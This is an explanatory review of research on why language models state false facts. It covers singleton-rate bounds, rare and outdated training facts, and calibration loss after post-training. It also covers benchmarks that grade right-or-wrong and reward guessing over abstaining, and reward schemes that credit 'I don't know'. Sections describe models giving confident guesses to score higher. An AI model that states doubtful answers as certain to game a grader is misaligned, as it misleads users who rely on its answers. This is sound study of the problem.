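Suppose the texts in A make up 70 per cent of the training text but only 60 per cent of the model's output. We can adjust the model by multiplying its probability for each of these texts by a number s, then rescaling all probabilities so that they total 1. At s = 1, the average training penalty changes at the rate p̂(A) − p(A) = −0.1, so raising s slightly above 1 lowers the penalty. Whenever δ is not zero, some adjustment of this kind would improve the model's predictions. If the model is flexible enough to make it, training should bring δ close to zero.

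This argument concerns where training tends to stop and doesn't measure δ in any particular model. Someone with access to the model and its training text could estimate δ by comparing how often training samples and generated samples exceed the cut-off. A small δ doesn't show that a model is good, since a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

Pretraining penalizes a model that always abstains. Obituaries state dates, and a model that gives those dates no probability incurs an enormous penalty. A pretrained model therefore learns to write "I don't know" about as often as people do in similar text. Adding more abstentions to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because the model still has to match the text that does state dates.

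### Estimating what the training text left out

The bound is useful only with an estimate of err_iiv. A good model can distinguish "Greetings" from "Greatings" because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so it can recognize a correct date only if the training text contained it. The next step is therefore to estimate how often prompts will involve facts that the training text didn't contain.

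Alan Turing found a way to do this, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Take one example out of the training set and check whether its fact also appears in the rest. It doesn't if the fact is a singleton, meaning that it occurs exactly once. The share of singletons therefore estimates how often a new example will contain an unseen fact. In symbols, let qᵢ be the probability that an example states fact i. After N independent examples, the expected chance that the next one states an unseen fact is

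Σ qᵢ (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ

and the expected share of examples that are singletons is

(1/N) × Σ N qᵢ (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹ = Σ qᵢ (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

These sums differ by a single factor of (1 − qᵢ) in each term, and the total difference is at most 1/N.

Kalai and colleagues apply the estimate to what they call arbitrary facts. For these, every possible answer is equally likely to be right, and the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N.

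When the training data never answers a question, the finished model contains no information about the right answer. The proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues therefore imagines that someone draws that answer at random after training ends. On average, no judge can then do better than a coin toss on the question. Unseen facts, which come up at a rate of about sr, add about half of sr to err_iiv, and the factor of 2 in the bound doubles this to sr. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

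err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if that number varies between questions. The third term allows for an unlucky sample.

Take 100 million training examples, a singleton rate of 20 per cent and 364 wrong dates per person. The second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. The third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146. The result is

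err ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

If δ were 0.03, at least 15 per cent of the model's replies to questions like those in its training data would be false, even though that data contained no errors.

With only 1,000 examples, the third term is about 2.42 and the bound is about −2.2. An error rate can't be negative, so the formula gives no guarantee. The allowance for sampling luck is larger than everything else in the formula, so the negative bound doesn't show that small training sets are safe. At a singleton rate of 20 per cent, the bound becomes positive at roughly 330,000 examples.

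The singletons indicate how many facts the model never saw, but they are not themselves the predicted errors. Kalai and colleagues also describe a model with δ = 0 that correctly repeats every fact in its training data, including those that appear once. On unseen questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. All its errors are therefore about facts it never saw, and its error rate is at most 13/√N above the singleton rate.

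The 2024 bound by Kalai and Vempala is weaker for birthdays than the 2025 version. It subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. For birthdays that term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing at any realistic singleton rate. It works for statements such as the sandwich sentence, which have far more false variants than true ones. The 2025 version also accounts for questions and abstentions, which the earlier one left out.

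The singleton result explains some errors better than others. Country capitals appear many times in any large body of text, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound requires almost no errors. This is consistent with how rarely models get them wrong. The result explains invented references poorly, because publications usually appear in several places and the bound therefore gives little reason to expect errors. The more likely cause is that the network stores titles unreliably.

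The more general bound, with err_iiv, also covers errors by models that are poorly suited to a task. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from only the two words before it. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" with "his mind". But it uses only the words "out of" in both cases, so its error rate across the pair is at least one half, however much text it was trained on. Kalai and colleagues also put letter-counting errors in this class.

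### Is next-word prediction to blame?

Kalai and colleagues point out that their bound uses only the probabilities of complete texts, and no step in the proof uses word order or the type of network. The bound therefore holds whether or not a model writes one token at a time. People often blame these errors on that way of writing, because once a model has written "Adam Kalai was born on", almost every natural continuation is a date, and it is too late to back out.

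Kalai and Vempala explain why training a model to predict one token at a time doesn't change this. Because token probabilities multiply, the penalties for the tokens add up to the penalty for the whole text. The same bound would therefore apply to a program that produced a whole page at once, if it were trained with the same penalty on complete pages. The errors come from the aim of matching the distribution of text, which such a program would share.

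The equivalence ignores how much computation is needed. Kalai and Vempala compare it to a book, which can be written out one word at a time even though composing it usually takes many revisions. A real network may start a sentence that it can't finish truthfully, and Kalai and colleagues accept that a particular design can add errors. They claim that these errors would occur even without next-word prediction, which leaves open whether next-word prediction makes things worse.

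### Experiments with repeated facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether errors rise with the singleton rate and fall with miscalibration, as the theory suggests. They began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence using only the item before it. The training statements came from the film database IMDb, and each listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns copied each fact a random number of times and drew 10,000 statements. They set the singleton rate by changing how unevenly they copied the facts. Each model generated 10,000 new statements, and they counted any that did not match a true record as a hallucination.

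As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The theory doesn't require the rates to be equal, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Miao and Kearns use the bound as a guide to the trend and don't check the inequality. With 10,000 examples, the third term of the 2025 formula would be 0.90, so that version guarantees nothing unless over 90 per cent of the facts are singletons.

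They then fine-tuned (trained further) four older language models, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on synthetic biographies. Each biography had seven details, including a birth date, a college and an employer. The singleton rates ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. With fewer singletons, the models learned faster and wrote fewer false biographies.

Miao and Kearns repeated a small part of the training data to change calibration without changing the singleton rate. This made the models overconfident about the repeated examples. In the smaller T5 model, at a singleton rate of about 28 per cent, they repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times during the last third of training, and the hallucination rate fell by about 40 per cent. The model's accuracy at completing a particular fact stayed roughly the same as before the repetition, whereas ordinary training would have raised it slightly.

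The results differed for GPT-2, where late repetition increased hallucinations and repetition at the start reduced them by only 8 to 10 per cent. Most chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the smaller reduction is probably the better guide to them, if either figure applies. Miao and Kearns suggest that the results differ because the two designs process text differently, but they didn't test this.

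These experiments support the predicted trend better than they support the proposed cause. A bigram model can attach an actor from one film to the director of another even if it has seen both records, so some of its errors come from its design rather than from missing facts. Raising the singleton rate in a sample of fixed size also gives the model more separate facts to learn, with fewer repetitions of each, which alone could increase errors. The repetition result could also arise because the model writes the favoured examples more often and so makes fewer errors, a bias that Miao and Kearns warn about.

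The experiments were also not fully independent of the theory. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the journal version lists two reviewers whose initials and institutions match Kalai's and Vempala's.

### Where the result applies

The theorem applies most directly to base models, because the argument for a small δ depends on the pretraining objective. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions found that it was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This is related evidence, but choosing among four options is much simpler than generating whole statements. Post-training can make δ large by teaching a model to abstain, so the theorem doesn't show that a finished chatbot must make such errors. It also doesn't explain why so many errors remain, which depends partly on how developers score their models.

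The proof also idealises the data by assuming that training examples are independent and free of errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these conditions fail, which is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Their 20 per cent singleton rate is an illustration, not a measurement of a real training set. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections of text, the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. If facts behave this way, collecting more text won't remove the problem.

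The theorem's most important assumption is that facts are arbitrary. Arithmetic follows rules, so a model can be right about a sum it has never seen, and the theorem gives no reason to expect errors there. Many other facts are partly predictable. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave almost no chance that a guess about an unseen fact will be true. In science, however, known facts make some guesses much more likely to be true than others. If each of a model's guesses has a 10 per cent chance of being true, it will produce about one discovery for every nine false statements.

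Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA sequence changes with given effects. The test answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. In both fields, models whose training sets had more singletons gave more correct new answers. Training data with fewer singletons may therefore lead models to make fewer false statements, but also fewer true ones that nobody had written down.

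## Which gaps and faults in the training data cause errors?

The singleton theorem covers only facts missing from error-free training text. Real training text also mentions some facts too rarely for a model to learn them, repeats popular mistakes, and includes outdated statements. Developers can add another fault by fine-tuning a model on facts it did not learn in pretraining.

### Facts that appear in few documents

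In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents could have taught a model the answer to each question in two quiz datasets. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", their program looked for documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough. In a sample of 300 matched documents that they read, a third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant.

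BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55 per cent when there were around ten thousand. The models in the study are now old, but later work still builds on the result.

People given the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the rarest questions, so those questions are probably not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many such documents but hardly changed on questions with few, because the first model had already failed most of those. The deletions removed about 30 per cent of the training text, so part of the fall may reflect a generally weaker model. *Tracing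 Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same link between frequency and recall in several languages. The link appeared early in training and grew stronger as training went on.

Larger models know more rare facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the replies automatically against databases. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

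quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀P + 0.46 × log₁₀S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. S stands in for the topic's frequency in the training data, which is mostly secret. Making a model ten times larger adds 1.48 to the sum in brackets, while ten times as many works on a topic adds only 0.46. By this formula, a tenfold larger model gains as much as it would from about 1,600 times as many works.

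The formula explains about 60 per cent of the variation in scores. One of the researchers co-founded the service that checked the references, but the other four compared its results with human judgements.

The largest model Smith and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic, though the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. This pair of topics exaggerates the pattern, because the correlation between topic size and DeepSeek's score across all 24 topics was only 0.02. Most of the other models showed a clear link, with a median correlation of 0.55.

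Newer models don't seem to know more rare facts than older models of the same size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 100 open models, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that depends more on reasoning, accuracy rose by about 2 points a month. Small models have therefore become better at reasoning without storing many more obscure facts.

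The test results call for caution because Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one got right, which makes accuracy follow model size more closely. The scoring also counts abstentions as failures, so a newer model that abstains more often will seem to know less than it does.

A fact can be rare in the training data even if its subject is famous. For well-known places and institutions, Li found that models gave the right name 73 per cent of the time but the right founding year only 47 per cent. A likely reason is that nearly every page about a famous bridge gives its name, while few give the year it opened.

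### Repetition without learning

Repeating facts helps a model learn them only if they make up enough of the training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained small models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. When they made up more than roughly 30 per cent, its accuracy rose quickly.

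They explain this by the model's limited capacity, which training uses wherever it reduces the prediction penalty most. If the biographies are a small enough share of the data, storing one reduces the penalty less than learning another general pattern in the web text. Larger models start storing biographies at a lower share, so the 30 per cent figure doesn't apply to a commercial chatbot.

Gu and colleagues got better results by randomly discarding some of the biographies, so that the model trained on the remaining ones more often. Adding short rephrasings of the facts also helped. A developer can therefore get a small model to learn more facts by leaving some out of the training data, though the model won't learn the ones left out.

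A model may also store a rare fact but fail to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, gave 13 models the text of a Wikipedia article up to a particular fact, such as the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. They counted the fact as stored if the model could usually supply it in this setting, and then asked about the same fact without the article.

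By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the 2,150 facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Facts from Wikipedia pages | Stored | Recalled, of those stored |
|---|---|---|
| Most viewed fifth | 99.5% | 84.6% |
| Least viewed fifth | 94.5% | 63.3% |

The definitions account for part of the gap between storage and recall. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it passed four questions, two of which reversed the order of the fact. The definitions don't explain why recall was so much worse for less viewed pages, since the same rules applied to more viewed ones. The near-perfect storage rate may not extend to the many facts outside Wikipedia that are probably less prominent in training data than even a little-read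 Wikipedia page.

Training on more documents about a fact can help if the model never learned it, but may be unnecessary if the model can already complete the original passage. Supplying the relevant passage with the question works in both cases. When Kandpal and colleagues did this with older models, the models were no less accurate on questions about rare facts than on other questions.

### Falsehoods that people repeat

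TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, tests for errors that models learn from people. Its 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and superstition, and invite answers based on common misconceptions. For example, a model asked what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot may answer that they get arthritis. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods, because a model that predicts human text well will give them a high probability.

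Human judges marked an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted as truthful. A separate mark recorded whether the answer was informative. The best model at the time was truthful on 58 per cent of questions, and people were truthful on 94 per cent.

Larger models generally did worse. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17 per cent less truthful than a related model with 125 million. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions that Lin and colleagues wrote in a similar form, which suggests that the form of the questions was not what confused them. Lin and colleagues had also removed some draft questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly, which could have contributed to the trend, but it also appeared in model families that they had not used for this filtering.

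This finding is now outdated, and it applied to models with little or no post-training. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA but improved greatly after training on human feedback. This suggests that the base model already contained much of the information needed to reject the misconceptions, and that post-training made the model more likely to use that information.

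High scores on the test have also become less informative. The questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could score about 80 per cent on the original multiple-choice version without looking at the question.

Comparing the wrong answers of unrelated models can help distinguish imitated falsehoods from guesses about rare facts. Models that learned the same misconception should make the same mistake. Li found that when two models from different companies both answered an obscure question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer only 2 per cent of the time on average.

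Adding more web text won't stop a model from imitating a falsehood if the new text repeats it. Filtering the training data could help, but a crude filter would also delete pages that quote a myth to correct it. The GPT-4 result shows that developers can reduce these errors considerably without first removing every false page.

### Tracing a false answer to its source

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (*HALoGEN*, 2025) searched training text for possible sources of individual errors and recorded whether it contained the correct fact, the false one, or neither. The result depended heavily on the kind of question.

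When older models wrote code, they sometimes imported Python packages that didn't exist. Of the 73 package names OLMo invented, 28 appeared in its public training data. Llama 3 70B's training data is not public, so the researchers searched a public web collection instead and found a higher share of its invented names, 21 of 29.

Most of the sources examined used names that were correct in the original program but wrong in the new one. Some of the names belonged to files in one programmer's own project, and others to discontinued packages or to parts of another package. A filter that checked only for false claims would have left these sources in.

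For questions about where US senators studied, by contrast, the training text often contained the right college, so the models had failed either to learn it or to recall it. Models also described meetings between historical figures whose lives didn't overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. The two names seldom appeared in the same document, so the training text probably contained no account of the meeting for the model to copy.

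Finding a matching document doesn't prove that it caused the error, because the model might have made the same mistake without it. Testing that would require removing the document and training the model again. *OLMoTrace* (2025) made the search for matching documents much faster. The tool compares an OLMo model's answer with all of its training data, several trillion tokens, and shows word-for-word matches within seconds. But it can miss a source that expresses the same claim in different words.

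### Outdated and competing statements

A model can repeat a statement that was true when it was written but has since become false. In 2024 Bowen Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 2, whose pretraining data ran to 2022, on questions whose answers change over time. The model mostly gave answers that had been right in earlier years, often around 2019. Fine-tuning it to answer as of 2022 improved its accuracy, so it had already learned at least some of the newer facts.

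In 2024, Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues found two reasons for this lag. New collections of web pages still contain a lot of old text, and software that removes duplicates misses many near-copies of older pages. The latest version of a fact has also had the least time to spread. The training data may therefore contain an old answer hundreds of times and its replacement only a few times.

Controlled experiments support the idea that a common statement can crowd out a rarer one, even if both are true. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that, in models trained from scratch on synthetic data, the error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of how many times more common the competing statement was. Larger models made more of these errors, as they once did on TruthfulQA.

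*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which existing models received further training on invented biographies. The text gave two people the same number of sentences but linked one of them to an institution more often. The models' preference shifted towards that person, even when only the other person met all the conditions in the question. The effect was about ten times stronger in Ministral than in Llama.

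Some facts have more than one well-documented version. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) introduces a test of whether models can recall several verified accounts of an obscure fact, or only the dominant one. An ordinary test with a single reference answer can't detect when a model omits the other accounts.

An outdated answer is fairly easy to tell from an invented one, such as a made-up birthday, because it was once correct. If a model gives the right answer once the question names a year, it has stored the newer fact but failed to choose it over the older one. Old pages are still useful in training, since people also ask who held an office ten years ago. Putting dates on training documents could help a model keep the versions apart. Changes after the end of the training data require new training or a search.

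### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Developers often fine-tune a model on questions with correct answers, and some of those answers may be new to the model. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested whether training on new answers makes a model less accurate on other questions. They used PaLM 2, a Google model, and questions based on the Wikidata database. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question many times with different example questions in the prompt. If it never gave the right answer, they labelled the fact unknown. They then created training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

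The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the others. As it learned them, its accuracy on separate test questions fell roughly in proportion to the number it had learned. Every training answer was correct, so false data couldn't explain the decline. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that such examples teach a model to state things its existing knowledge doesn't support.

Katie Kang and colleagues proposed a more specific mechanism the same year, in which a model answers unfamiliar questions the way it learned to answer them during fine-tuning. They tested this by changing the answers attached to unfamiliar multiple-choice questions in the training set. On new unfamiliar questions, the fine-tuned model's choices moved towards the same mix of answers. If the training answer had been "I don't know", the model tended to abstain.

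The two accounts are compatible. Kang and colleagues explain what a model does when it lacks the answer, while Gekhman and colleagues also found harm to knowledge the model already had. Calderon and colleagues mention this kind of interference as one possible reason why models fail to express facts they have stored.

Further pretraining on new facts can cause similar errors. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that these errors got worse as the number of training updates rose, whether the increase came from more data or smaller batches. The study suggests that the number of updates may have been the only setting that mattered.

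Models can invent facts even without fine-tuning. In a small synthetic experiment in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), a model began giving wrong details about people who were not in its original training data soon after it started to learn facts about those who were. It was less confident in these wrong answers than in its answers about people from the training data.

Developers can check whether fine-tuning caused an error by asking the same question of the model from before fine-tuning. If that version answered correctly, the error didn't come from a gap in the pretraining data. Gekhman and colleagues avoided most of the damage by stopping training before the model had learned many of the unknown examples, or by removing those examples. Neither method teaches the model the missing facts. Kang and colleagues instead kept the unfamiliar questions and replaced their answers with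 "I don't know".

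## Why do the errors survive later training?

Post-training can make a model abstain more often or less often. Kang and colleagues, for example, taught a model to say "I don't know". Rewarding a model for declining doubtful questions should make false answers rarer. But if developers reward only correct answers, the model does best by answering everything, even when it has almost no chance of being right.

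Kalai and colleagues accept that post-training has reduced some errors, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They argue that many other errors remain because developers judge their models by tests that reward guessing.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training can harm calibration is OpenAI's 2023 result for GPT-4, mentioned earlier, which came from multiple-choice questions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration for answers in the model's own words. They sampled many answers to each question and had another model shorten each one, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They tested models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters on four sets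 of questions, asking for a single word, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Post-trained models were not reliably well calibrated in any of the three styles.

Their explanation, much like the earlier argument for a small δ, is that pretraining should remove any miscalibration that is easy to correct, because correcting it lowers the training penalty. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward instead, so nothing comparable keeps the model's confidence in line with its accuracy.

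A reward for correct answers can improve accuracy while damaging calibration. Suppose a base model gives 3 July as someone's birthday with a probability of 40 per cent and two other dates with 30 per cent each, and these probabilities are accurate. Sampling from them produces the right date 34 per cent of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²). Always answering "3 July" raises this to 40 per cent, so the reward favours it. But repeated samples from the model will then agree 100 per cent of the time on a date that has a 40 per cent chance of being right.

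The method of post-training also matters. In the plots in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), the worst-calibrated models are those tuned by direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The chat format may cause some of the miscalibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested tuned models only in that format, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of the tuning. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

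Worse calibration doesn't always mean more false statements, since teaching a model to abstain also raises δ. A model that answered every question wrongly but stated 0 per cent confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated. The harmful change is when a model states a doubtful answer as if it were certain, as in the birthday example.

### Do graders prefer confident answers?

Much of post-training relies on people or other models to judge which answers are better. If these graders prefer a confident, detailed answer to an honest "I don't know", the model will learn to give the confident answer.

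Kalai and colleagues find signs of this in WildBench, a test in which language models grade replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A grader who follows these instructions could well give "I don't know" a lower mark than an invented answer. Kalai and colleagues also cite a finding that model graders sometimes accept long, incorrect solutions to math problems.

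This is fairly weak evidence about preference. The WildBench point is inferred from the instructions, not from the marks that graders gave. A grader may also accept a long wrong proof because it can't follow the proof, rather than because it favours confidence. Neither observation concerns human graders.

### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong grading

Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, regardless of anyone's preferences. A guess can never score less than an abstention. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, at least one must be above zero, so guessing that answer scores more on average. For example, a birthday picked at random scores 1/365 of a point on average, while an abstention scores zero.

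Kalai and colleagues compare a model that abstains whenever it is unsure with a copy that guesses instead. The copy scores higher on every test that marks an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so a few separate hallucination tests will do little to change the overall ranking.

To see how common this grading is, they examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining:

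- GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, which are multiple-choice tests
- BIG-Bench Hard, which mixes multiple-choice questions with short answers
- Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH, where a grader compares the final answer with a reference
- IFEval, which checks whether a text follows instructions
- SWE-bench, which runs tests on software repairs
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions

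The exception was WildBench, which may give an abstention partial credit.

The count shows how these tests are graded, but the tests aren't all equally relevant to false statements. IFEval includes tasks such as writing a summary without commas, where a model has little reason to answer "I don't know". The sample is also small and now more than a year old. One of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025, and Artificial Analysis now includes false answers in its main index. HELM, the Stanford project behind another of the leaderboards, also has tests outside its main list in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer.

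### Stating the penalty

Subtracting points for wrong answers, as the net score does, removes this incentive. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60 per cent sure of an answer has an expected score of

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

An abstention scores zero, so the model should abstain. Answering pays only above 75 per cent confidence. A test can create the same incentive by giving 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer, since answering at 60 per cent confidence is then worth only 0.6. (The 2025 preprint pairs the 75 per cent threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

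India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and earlier versions of the American SAT have used penalties of this kind, and candidates knew the rule in advance. Kalai and colleagues want the rule stated in tests for language models too, and they want to add such open rubrics to established benchmarks instead of building new ones. The best amount of guessing depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often does better when it is small, and a model that abstains often does better when it is large. Stating the penalty means one model can do well at any size by adjusting how often it abstains.

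In one test on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini originally abstained on 63 per cent of the questions. When prompted to make its best guess, it abstained on fewer than 2 per cent. Its accuracy rose from 16 to 22 per cent, but its error rate rose from 21 to 77 per cent. Only about one in ten of the additional answers was right, so the model had been declining questions that it would mostly have got wrong.

### An experiment with four leading models

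Kalai and colleagues also tested whether open rubrics would change which of two methods a developer should prefer. In February 2026 they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The ordinary method was to ask each question once. The other was a consistency check, in which the model answered twice independently and judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise it abstained.

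They ran both methods first without a stated scoring rule, then with one equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9. Each cell in the table gives the result for the ordinary method, then for the check. The wrong-answer column is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct, rule unstated | Wrong, rule unstated | Score at penalty 1, rule unstated | Score at penalty 0, rule stated | Score at penalty 1, rule stated |
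|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | about 28%, 9% | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | about 44%, 14% | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | about 47%, 15% | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | about 30%, 20% | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

Without a stated rule, the check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated rule, the check scored higher for every model at every penalty, including zero.

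At penalty 0, errors don't lower the score and abstaining is pointless, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt asking the model to pick the better of its two answers. The method that won at penalty 0 was therefore different from the one that had lost when no rule was stated. At penalty 1, the check won whether or not the model was told the rule, so the penalty itself explains that reversal. Stating the rule lets a developer use one system that abstains when errors are penalized and guesses when they are not.

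The results at penalties 3 and 9 are harder to explain by incentives alone. With the ordinary method, all four models scored below zero at both penalties, even though the prompt included the scoring rule. They would have scored higher by declining every question. At penalty 3, answering was worthwhile only above 75 per cent confidence, but the negative scores mean that fewer than 75 per cent of the answers each model gave were right. At penalty 9, fewer than 90 per cent were right.

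Kalai and colleagues report that, with one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still didn't abstain enough. A correct incentive at the time of the test was therefore not sufficient. The models may have been unable to judge their chances of being right, or they may have learned a habit of answering in earlier training that one sentence in a prompt couldn't undo. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The check also raised scores at these penalties, so a second answer from the same model contained some information about errors that wasn't used in the first answer.

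As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be, so even a model that followed stated penalties perfectly would have to infer from the question how serious an error would be.

### Do benchmark scores drive training choices?

The incentive account can explain today's chatbots only if developers let accuracy scores influence how they build models. Kalai and colleagues state that these scores affect developers' choices of data, architectures and algorithms. Three of the four researchers have worked at OpenAI and are in a good position to know, but their paper cites no study or internal record of such decisions.

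The public evidence that benchmark scores shape training is circumstantial. Google reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam in its description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI has published results on many of the same tests. Companies clearly care about these scores, but publishing a score doesn't prove that it determined how the company trained the model.

Leaderboards don't force every developer to maximise accuracy, though they may still put cautious models at a disadvantage. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro even though each was slightly less accurate on factual questions than its predecessor. OpenAI's published guidelines also rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one.

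Right-or-wrong scoring can also affect a model more directly when it is used as the reward in reinforcement learning. A program or another model checks each answer, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Researchers can test the effect of this scoring by changing only the reward.

### Training with a reward for abstention

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a reward. (They are a different group from the one behind SimpleQA.) One gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The other gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer.

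Their training method, GRPO, samples a group of replies to each question and compares each reply's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group contains one abstention and one false answer. Both get −1 under the two-way reward, so neither has an advantage and training doesn't favor either one. They get 0 and −1 under the three-way reward, which gives the abstention an advantage of +1 and the false answer −1. If a group contains a correct answer and an abstention, the correct answer gets the positive advantage and the model learns to abstain less on that question.

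The table shows averages over four question sets that the models answered without any documents. The abstention figures are what is left after subtracting the right and wrong answers from the total.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right, wrong, abstained | Qwen 2.5 7B: right, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1%, 53.1%, 14.8% | 22.7%, 61.4%, 15.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8%, 75.2%, 0% | 21.3%, 78.7%, 0% |
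| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 19.9%, 33.5%, 46.6% | 9.8%, 11.3%, 78.9% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7%, 63.3%, 0% | 28.6%, 70.6%, 0.8% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0%, 20.5%, 48.5% | 18.6%, 12.9%, 68.5% |

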